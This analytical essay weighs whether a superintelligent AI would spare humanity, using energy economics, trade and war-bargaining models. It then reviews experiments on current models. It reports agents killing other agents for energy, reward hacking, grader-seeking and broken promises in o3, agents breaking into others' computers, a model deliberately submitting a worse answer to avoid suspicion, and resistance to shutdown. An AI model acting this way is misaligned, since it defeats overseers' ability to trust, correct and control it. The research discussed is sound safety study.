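Space would give machines room to grow in places where people can't easily live. Companies are already planning to put data centers there for commercial reasons. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI data centers. The same month Google announced Project Suncatcher and said it aimed to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centers. The main attraction is sunlight. Google estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground.

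Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A one-gigawatt orbital data center would need about 3.3 square kilometers of solar panels, at 300 watts per square meter. It would also need at least 1.2 square kilometers of radiators, since a panel near room temperature sheds roughly 800 watts per square meter, counting both sides. At an optimistic 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the whole data center would weigh 10,000 tons. Launching it would cost $20 billion at $2,000 per kilogram, or $2 billion at the $200 per kilogram that Google hopes for by the mid-2030s.

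Gravity is a smaller obstacle than these prices suggest. Lifting a kilogram entirely free of the Earth takes about 17 kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly what an American home uses in 14 hours. A superintelligence could presumably build much cheaper rockets.

But it would have to build them on Earth, along with the chips, panels and mining machines, until it had a complete industry somewhere else. Moving into space could therefore add to the pressure on people at first and relieve it in the long run. The move also does little about the threat branch of the habitat argument. A machine in the asteroid belt would be hard to switch off, but people on Earth could still build a rival to it.

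### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them. A machine that could collect all the sunlight in the solar system would therefore give up only one part in 2.2 billion by leaving the Earth's share alone.

A machine that has not yet expanded that far would give up a much larger share of what it could collect by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The table compares the Earth's sunlight with the total the machine could collect, including that sunlight.

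| How far the machine has expanded | Share it gives up by sparing the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|
| Only on the Earth | All of it |
| Space collectors that catch ten times the Earth's sunlight | 9% |
| Space collectors that catch a thousandth of the Sun's output | One part in 2.2 million |
| Collectors all around the Sun | One part in 2.2 billion |

People would be in the most danger during the first years, shown at the top of the table, when the machine has only the Earth. A machine in a hurry might ruin the planet then, even if it would have had no reason to disturb it a century later.

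Sunlight is also the measure most favorable to the view that a machine would spare the Earth. The Earth contains about half of the material in the four rocky planets, so a machine that needed rock and metal would give up a great deal by sparing it. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, but extracting material from a star would be much harder than mining a planet.

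The collectors would also have to let through light that crops can use. If they lay between the Sun and the Earth, they would give off waste heat as infrared, which could help warm the Earth but couldn't grow crops. A gap would need to follow the Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't move out of the way, the machine would have to leave a gap along the whole orbit and would lose about one part in 23,000 of the Sun's light.

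A superintelligence would still give up little by leaving the Earth alone, and many people conclude that it would do so. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) answers with a comparison to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. One part in 2.2 billion of his $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He might spend the money on something, but mainly because he wanted it, not because he was rich.

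Yudkowsky adds that if the machine did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Human bodies need so little power that a tiny fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth could keep everyone alive.

The comparison with Arnault shows that a loss isn't worth accepting just because it is small. But it assumes that the machine wants all the sunlight it can get, and some machines might want only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. A lazy machine might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. And if a machine had a hundred wants, a single one without a limit would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's energy.

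The first reply is convincing as long as companies are free to keep building. The claim about unlimited wants is weaker because it depends on which goals training produces and how the machine balances them. The machine may want something without limit but give that want very little weight compared with its other goals.

Sparing the Earth would take so little from the machine that even a weak reason to do so could be enough. Over a billion years, the sunlight that reaches the Earth adds up to less than six months of the Sun's total output. If a war with people would delay the machine's collectors by more than six months, the machine would lose less energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight for a billion years than by fighting. Kindness, trade and the risk of losing a war could also be reasons to spare the Earth.

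### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Some researchers who take the danger of an AI takeover very seriously still doubt that a machine would care so little about people that it would kill them for a trivial gain. One of them puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. This researcher argues that people spend well over a millionth of their resources on the welfare of weaker creatures, though evolution was not directed at making them do so. If a machine controlled the Sun's entire output and gave people a millionth of it, they would have about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

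AI systems may have more ways to become slightly kind than early humans did. They learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Having many different preferences also makes a mind more likely to include some concern for people. And a machine would face little pressure to lose a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy.

The skeptics' best answer is that "kindness" could mean many things. *Niceness is unnatural* lists details of human niceness, such as how long patience lasts and how to deal with cheats. If a very different mind settled these details in its own way, people probably wouldn't recognize the result as nice. It might grant everyone's wishes literally and let them ruin themselves, or it might change people into something it liked better, much as a person who cared about fish might prefer making them cleverer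 to giving them what fish want.

Competition could also erode a slight preference for helping people. If many AI systems were competing for resources, those that gave a little to people would fall slightly behind. The sunlight they gave up would be too little to matter by itself, but concern for people might also slow a system down in the early years, when the Earth is most of what there is to compete for.

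Neither side has much evidence. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, so nobody knows how common kindness is among intelligent minds. But it seems overconfident to claim that a machine trained on human behavior would have no concern for people.

The amount of concern needed to protect people depends on when the machine acts. If a millionth of its concern is for people, that is easily enough for it to leave them the sunlight they need once it has the whole Sun, but may not be enough for it to accept a month's delay at the beginning. If the machine doubles in size every year, a month's delay would leave it about 6% smaller at every later date until growth stops. Slight concern for people is therefore a better reason to hope that some survive than to expect a safe transition.

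### When trade would keep people alive

People might also survive by being useful to machines. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each can concentrate on the work that requires it to give up the least other production, a principle called comparative advantage.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 circuits or clean 20 solar panels, while a person can design 1 circuit or clean 4 panels. The machine is better at both jobs. But for each panel it cleans, the machine could have designed 5 circuits instead, while the person could have designed only a quarter of one.

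If 40 panels need cleaning each day, the machine would spend two hours on them and design 200 fewer circuits. A person can do the job in ten hours. If the machine pays the person the value of 40 circuits to do it, the machine gains the value of 160 circuits. The person earns the value of 40 circuits instead of the 10 they could have designed in that time.

The example leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the machine could use them to run more computers, which would design 150 circuits a day. The person's work frees the machine to design 200, so it does better by leaving the person alone. If better chips raised the 150 to 500, the machine would gain 300 circuits a day by taking the land and energy, even though the person would still have a comparative advantage in cleaning panels. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who reached the Americas did not always gain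 more by trading with the people who lived there than by taking their land.

If the machine respected property rights, a landowner could rent out the plot for nearly 500 circuits a day and live very well. But someone without land could not afford food even if the machine were perfectly honest, because their work would be worth at most 200 circuits a day and the land needed to feed them would cost 500.

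This point could come early. The world has about 6,000 square meters of farmland and pasture per person. Covered in solar panels that yield 40 watts per square meter, that much land would supply about 240 kilowatts, enough for roughly 240 AI chips at a kilowatt each. Once good land was scarce, the machine would gain by leaving it to people only if each person's work was worth more to it than the work of all those chips. If factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into food energy, feeding a person would take only about one kilowatt, but a superintelligence might still gain more by using that power to run a chip.

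Thompson is more hopeful, and a short formula makes his point about patient machines exact. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything now, *T* what it can take each year without discouraging people from working, and *s* what it gets each year after it has ruined them. If δ is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one, it holds back when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the machine holds back if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it would have no natural lifespan. He warns that designing machines to care only about the short term could backfire by making them greedier.

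The weak point in this argument is *s*. If the machine could put the land to better use itself, *s* might be 60 instead of 10. It would then get more each year without people than it could take from them. A more patient machine would have more reason to remove people, since it would value the extra income for longer.

Thompson also considers a machine that gets only one chance to take what people have. People could refuse to produce more than they need to live, leaving little to steal, and the machine might then pay them in advance to produce more. In his model, the worst outcome requires an impatient machine and people who can neither punish it nor escape it. But withholding work would not influence a machine that had no use for human work.

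### Whether people would be like ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a lot of useful work for humans. They could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for leaks inside walls, or chase other insects away from crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3. For perhaps $5 a day, they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

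Grace thinks people don't hire ants because they can't talk to them. A simple deal such as "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden" would benefit both sides. A superintelligence could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

A machine that found people useful might still not trade fairly with them. It might instead manage them much as beekeepers manage bees. Beekeepers can't negotiate with bees, but they profit from them by breeding them, calming them with smoke, moving their hives and replacing their honey with cheap syrup. A machine could keep people healthy and even comfortable, but they would have lost all say over their future.

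Other critics expect people to be useful to AI only briefly. Human bodies are the best tool for very few goals, and a machine that could rebuild the world could presumably make better workers out of the same materials. One critic doubts there will ever be a time when AI can take control but would not yet gain from replacing people. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, but points out that it could become very powerful before then. As long as AI needs people for its chips and electricity, people have a lot to bargain with.

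### Bargaining instead of war

Even a machine that expects to win a war should usually prefer a deal, because war destroys things both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players dividing $100. Each could pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

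The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this model to AI. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, the machine has a 70% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself.

- The machine can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it should accept any larger share.
- People can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so they should accept any deal that leaves the machine less than 0.8.

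Any split that gives the machine between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both sides than war. In general, the range runs from *p* − *c*ₘ to *p* + *c*ₕ, where *p* is the machine's chance of winning and *c*ₘ and *c*ₕ are the damage war would do to the machine and to humans.

The range disappears if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose the machine still puts its chance at 70%, but people think it is only 40%. The machine wants at least 0.6, and people won't let it have more than 0.5. Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are especially likely between people and AI. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools and put their own chance of winning at 100%.

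Fearon points out that ignorance alone can't explain a war, since the two sides could tell each other how strong they are. But each side gains by exaggerating its strength. An AI with hidden abilities may also be unable to prove it has them without giving people a chance to prepare for them.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human power, because he thinks bargaining models don't apply to a far stronger machine. People don't negotiate with an anthill they are about to step on. In the model, a machine with a 99% chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1% of what is at stake would demand at least 98.9%, leaving people at most 1.1%.

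The Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If the whole output were at stake, even a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing would do better to let people keep their sunlight than to fight them for it. This may be the strongest argument for coexistence with a machine that is indifferent to people. But it works only if the machine can be confident that people will keep their side of the deal and never build a rival. The machine also has to reach that deal early, when the Earth's resources are most of what is at stake.

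### Why a deal might not hold

A deal can fail even when both sides know the odds, because the balance of power may change after they make it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* (2023), a lecture from a course on international relations, sets out a simple two-round model. In each round the two sides divide something worth 1. A war in the first round settles both divisions.

Suppose the machine has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 70% chance in the second round, and a war still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 from each of the two rounds, minus 0.1 for the war, for a total of 1.3. If they keep the peace, the machine can give them at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round it will be strong enough to demand 0.8, leaving them 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to them, so they attack while they are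 still likely to win.

Both sides could have done better. If the machine gave people 0.9 now and 0.45 later, they would have 1.35 in total and it would have 0.65, more than the 0.5 it could expect from an early war. But once it had grown stronger, it could break its promise and demand 0.8. People can see this in advance, so they have little reason to rely on the promise.

In this model, people always attack first if the machine's chance of winning will more than double. A machine that starts with a 70% chance can't double it. Even if it were certain to win later, it could keep the peace by giving people a little over half of the first round. The risk of this kind of war is therefore highest while AI is still fairly weak but improving quickly. The political scientist Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

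Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve as developers add computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI can speed up its own development. Some agreements would also change the balance of power. A machine would be weaker in every later dispute if it agreed to have an off switch, and stronger if people agreed to let it improve itself. Neither side can easily make a small concession on these points without putting itself at risk later.

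If a war did begin, the two sides might find it hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that holds back while the other doesn't gets nothing, and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies build this confidence by keeping to limits that both sides recognize, such as sparing cities and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centers may stand inside human cities.

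Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a clear border to respect. He also proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better and giving AI systems some legal rights. A border might help with AI of roughly human power, but a machine that kept growing more powerful could eventually ignore it.

It may also help to give AI systems what they want while doing so takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues for this but concedes that it would stop working as a safeguard once AI systems were vastly more powerful than humanity.

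*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. Two machines might do this by inspecting each other's code, for example. But people can't yet read a modern AI system's intentions from its inner workings, so they might not be able to tell a binding promise from an empty one. The machines could then reach reliable agreements with one another and leave people out.

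### Whether greater intelligence brings moral insight

The most hopeful version of coexistence relies on moral reasoning rather than trade or deterrence. If there are moral truths and people discover them by thinking, a superintelligence should discover more of them, and it might treat people well because it saw that it ought to. The philosopher Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Someone who starts by giving reasons to defend their own interests may come to see that the same reasons apply to strangers. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to people they once excluded, and better arguments probably played some part.

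Critics reply that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand a victim's feelings and use that knowledge to cheat them. Bostrom accepts that some moral facts might motivate any fully rational being. But a machine could plan very well and still lack whatever other part of rationality would make it respond to those facts.

The human record is also mixed. People now know far more about how animals feel than they did a century ago, yet they kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Some people have stopped eating meat because of this knowledge, but it has not reduced the total.

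Even a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might not spare people. The truth might be that everyone should maximize happiness, no matter whose it is. The land that supports one person could power 240 chips instead, and if each chip could run a mind as happy as a human one, the machine might conclude that it had a duty to take the land.

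## What experiments show about the goals of present AI systems

The two sides disagree most clearly about what training does to a machine's goals. Defenders of the habitat argument fear that training produces systems that pursue survival, resources or high scores at people's expense. Many critics expect it to produce systems that do their tasks and have absorbed a good deal of human morality. Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have tested current AI systems in ways that bear on the disagreement.

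### Agents in a world short of energy

The experiment closest to the habitat argument puts AI agents in a small simulated world where they need energy to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) bases this world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. In the new version, a language model controls each agent. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can collect energy, give it away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no goal.

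In one run with plenty of energy and no way to attack or share, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced until the population was growing exponentially. Other runs capped the population at 60. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini result seems to count against premise 4, that a machine has a reason to keep expanding its habitat. The GPT-4o result doesn't clearly support the premise, because agents can explore without taking more.

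In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy source. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 turns, and killing its neighbor could roughly double that. They then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

In a separate test, researchers told a single agent to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version but crossed a poison zone in another, whose prompt included a warning that an agent that stepped into the zone would die soon.

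| Model | Attacked its neighbor | Attacked when told it was a game | Carried out the task, safe route | Carried out the task, deadly route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
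| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami see these results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think the models learned from human writing. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. But in the table, five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of the ordinary trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Masumori and Ikegami count among the larger models, never attacked and always headed into the poison.

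The models that walked into the poison don't refute the habitat argument. Bostrom's machine values survival only as a means to finish its task, so it should be willing to die if that is the only way to finish. The models that turned back look more like animals with an instinct to survive, although they may have predicted that they would die before reaching the treasure.

The samples are also very small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% would then be a drop from five attacks to one. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The zero rates are also uncertain, because a model that attacked in 39% of all such situations would still have about a 5% chance of making no attacks in six trials.

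The wording of the prompt may also explain the attacks, since it told agents that they could "attack and kill" others. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behavior with milder wording, but they couldn't rule out that the models were treating the task as a game. A model with no stated goal has to infer what it is supposed to do, and in most games with an energy bar the player is supposed to stay alive. A model playing such a game would attack in the same situations as one that had its own survival as a goal. The victims were other AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would treat people. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

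### Cheating, reward-seeking and power-seeking

There is much more evidence about how AI systems pursue high scores. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from an automated grader that scores what the system does. This can go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A system cheats on a task, or "reward hacks", when it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an AI that played a boat-racing game by going around in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Reward-seeking means working out what the grader would reward and acting on that. Power-seeking means trying to get things that would help with many goals, such as money, computing power, access to other systems or freedom from correction.

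A system can cheat without seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat had no concept of a grader. A system that does seek reward might notice that it could rig the tests for its code, but write the code honestly because it thinks a grader would probably catch it. It would behave as the developers wanted, but it would have a reason to cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

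Much more capable models than the boat-racing program also cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that METR, an independent evaluator, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model planted code in its trial submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Some unfinished versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, often searched for and read the program that would grade them.

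Cheating of this kind is weak evidence of whether a model wants power. A student who copies homework probably wants only a better grade. A system that did want power might cheat very little, because getting caught would make people trust it less. But frequent cheating shows that a system's goals differ from its users' goals, and that users' wishes don't always restrain it. This supports a small part of premise 1. The rest of that premise, that the system has goals reaching far into the future, needs other evidence.

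### Models that side with their grader

It is hard to tell a reward-seeker from a system that wants to do what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate them by giving a model false beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. The documents describe a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite.
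2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents describe only what each authority likes and never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behavior to imitate. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes carry more weight. Højmark and colleagues measure it as

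Δ = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂

Here *R*₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader prefers that behavior, *R*₂ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the other authority prefers it, and logit *R* is ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preferences more than the other authority's. The logarithms make common and rare behaviors comparable.

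Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They began with matters of taste in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader more in all three conflicts. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, the model's choices changed much less from version to version. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to authority in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

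The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
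|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise (Δ of about 0.7). In the late version, it multiplied them by about 68 (Δ of about 4.2). A second test, in which the model could benefit from falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior. This suggests that developers with a reliable grader could make such a model much more honest, but the honesty would depend on the model's belief that it was being graded. People will also find it harder to check AI systems' work as the systems become more capable.

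To test their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. When gpt-oss-120b chose between coding styles, this training raised the grader's average advantage from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the advantage rose from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat in one way seems to have made both models more attentive to graders in general.

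The main result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat it with the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not be a reward-seeker, or the false beliefs may not have influenced it enough, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Either way, the published evidence is too weak to support the claim by Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, that models now become reward-seekers "pretty convergently."

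The method also can't show why a model seeks its grader's approval. Approval might be a goal in itself, or it might be a way to avoid retraining so that the model can pursue some other goal later. The second is much closer to the machine in the habitat argument, but the two would look the same in these tests.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Developers train AI systems on a growing variety of tasks, and this variety could encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model. A system can score well by using a skill that works on one kind of task, or by following a general habit of working out what the grader rewards.

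Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. With 10 kinds of task, the system gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a good method for every one, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. In both cases it can practice thinking about the grader in all 10,000 attempts, so that general habit gains an advantage as the tasks become more varied.

In the simplified model, the habit can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in how common the habit is initially can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly fixed factor.

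Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops this kind of reasoning into a more general theory and proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. This could explain why reward-seeking grew in o3, but the o3 study did not test that explanation because it did not vary the range of tasks.

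Careful reasoning and trying to give users what they asked for work almost everywhere, as reward-seeking does, so varied training should strengthen all three habits. Reward-seeking scores higher than honest effort only on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, so the quality of the graders may matter as much as the variety of the tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking apply equally well to several other motives that lead to good performance in training. Even if the theory is right, it may not be enough to tell which of these motives a particular system has.

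### From high scores to power

A system whose only goal is a high score on its current task is very different from the machine in the habitat argument. A fifty-year plan would not raise its score, and covering a continent with solar panels would do little to raise it, though the system may still do serious damage in the meantime.

Meinke gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 and also took over an internal group of computers that OpenAI used for evaluations. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded these particular actions, and that the agents arrived at them by pursuing a high score. If that is right, they sought access to other people's computers as a means to another goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. This is probably the best real example of such behavior so far. It also fits the view that present systems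 have fairly limited goals, since nothing in Meinke's account suggests that the agents took the computers for any longer-term purpose.

Some models also try to hide what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model got hold of a test's answers without permission. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

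Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to take control of the grading. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back, so the threat branch of the habitat argument would apply to it. No experiment described here has shown a model doing this on its own initiative over a long period. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers such motives a substantial concern, but calls the misalignment of current systems "still somewhat incoherent". It also describes its own account of how these motives could lead to human disempowerment as speculative.

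In tests, some models have also acted against being shut down or replaced. Clark's veto argument predicts this kind of behavior, but Clark considers it an open question whether the leading models internally represent shutdown as something to avoid.

### Role-play, conflicting instructions and suspicion of tests

Critics of these experiments often say that the models are only playing a part. Language models learn partly from stories, and a prompt about two starving agents reads like the start of one. The simulation gives this objection some support, because a single sentence about a game may have changed how GPT-4o behaved. Masumori and Ikegami draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that because GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt mentioned a game, its attacks without that sentence may have reflected a real survival instinct. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with or without the sentence,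 and there were too few trials to be confident in either interpretation.

Role-play can also do real harm. A model playing a ruthless survivor while it controls a power station could cut off people's electricity whether or not it has a stable goal of surviving. The distinction between role-play and a stable goal matters more for predicting what a much more capable system would do. A model playing a part should stop when the situation no longer resembles the story, whereas one with a stable goal should pursue it in many different settings.

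Another objection is that the promise test gives the model conflicting instructions, to keep its word and to finish the job, so it must fail at one of them whatever its goals are. This is a fair criticism of tests that only count how often a model misbehaves. It has less force against the o3 result, because both copies faced the same conflict and differed only in their beliefs about who wanted what. The conflict alone can't explain why one copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%.

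Many scenarios are also artificial. The two agents with 20 units of energy could kill, share or wait to die, and real systems seldom face such a choice. An experiment like this can show what a model is capable of doing, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use. Rare situations still matter when a system is widely used. Nobody knows the real figures, but if such a dilemma came up once in a million tasks and a model behaved badly in half of those cases, a company that ran ten million tasks a day would have five incidents a day.

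The hardest problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues told models in the prompt what the grader wanted, some recognized the setup. GPT-5.5 treated the choice between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so, so it gave the reassuring answer for the reason that worried the researchers. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore don't show how common such reasoning is.

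Training a model on documents that give it false beliefs avoids some of this problem, since nothing in the prompt reveals the test. But Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models may notice that the beliefs were planted, and may then hide their real preferences.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only in part. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in about 30% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

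### Evidence that training can produce good values

Some evidence suggests that developers can train good behavior and that it can spread beyond the training tasks. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model in realistic situations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported improvements on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with their own data. The open model GPT-OSS-20B improved in subject areas that the training had left out and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

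These results show that training can make good behavior broader and more robust. They can't show that the behavior comes from good motives, because a model might instead have learned that graders like truthfulness. Testing OpenAI's improved model with Højmark's method would help distinguish these two explanations.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the same uncertainty as an opportunity. Training determines a system's behavior more tightly than its motives, so a system might keep good motives even if some of its training rewards greedy or harmful behavior. Developers would have to encourage the right motives deliberately, since several motives could lead to the same actions.

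*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose its own rewards while answering questions, mostly about itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they produced very different personalities. One model's answers professed love for the universe, another's were those of a Party loyalist, and another's claimed to deserve full marks. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project, and a model's answers about itself may have little to do with how it would act. The result is still weak evidence against the idea that training pushes every system toward the same character.

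Training on human writing doesn't support either side as strongly as its proponents would like. Heylighen expects models to absorb human decency from this writing, while Masumori and Ikegami think models learned from it to kill for energy. Both could be right. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o had both learned from large amounts of human text, but in the simulation Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its last energy with a neighbor, while GPT-4o took its neighbor's.

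### What further experiments could settle

The obstacle branch of the habitat argument would be more convincing if agents on long, ordinary tasks regularly gathered more money or computing power than the work required, when their instructions didn't mention survival or scores. It would be especially worrying if more capable models did this more often and continued when they could see that it harmed people. Premise 4 would look weaker if agents took what they needed and returned what was left, as developers would want.

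Højmark's method could also test the threat branch. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that its operators will soon retrain it, and another to believe that they won't. If only the first copy began to hide its abilities or make backups of itself, that would be good evidence that it treated human control as an obstacle. If both copies behaved the same way in a wide range of settings, and checks confirmed that each held its intended belief, people would have less reason to fear that branch in systems of that kind.

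Experiments in which models stayed honest after coming to believe that nobody was grading them would support the view that training can give machines decent values. That view would be weaker if reward-seeking also grew in other companies' training runs, especially if it survived their safety training. Researchers did not find reward-seeking in Olmo 3, so there are now two differing results, and repeating the experiment on other companies' models is more urgent.

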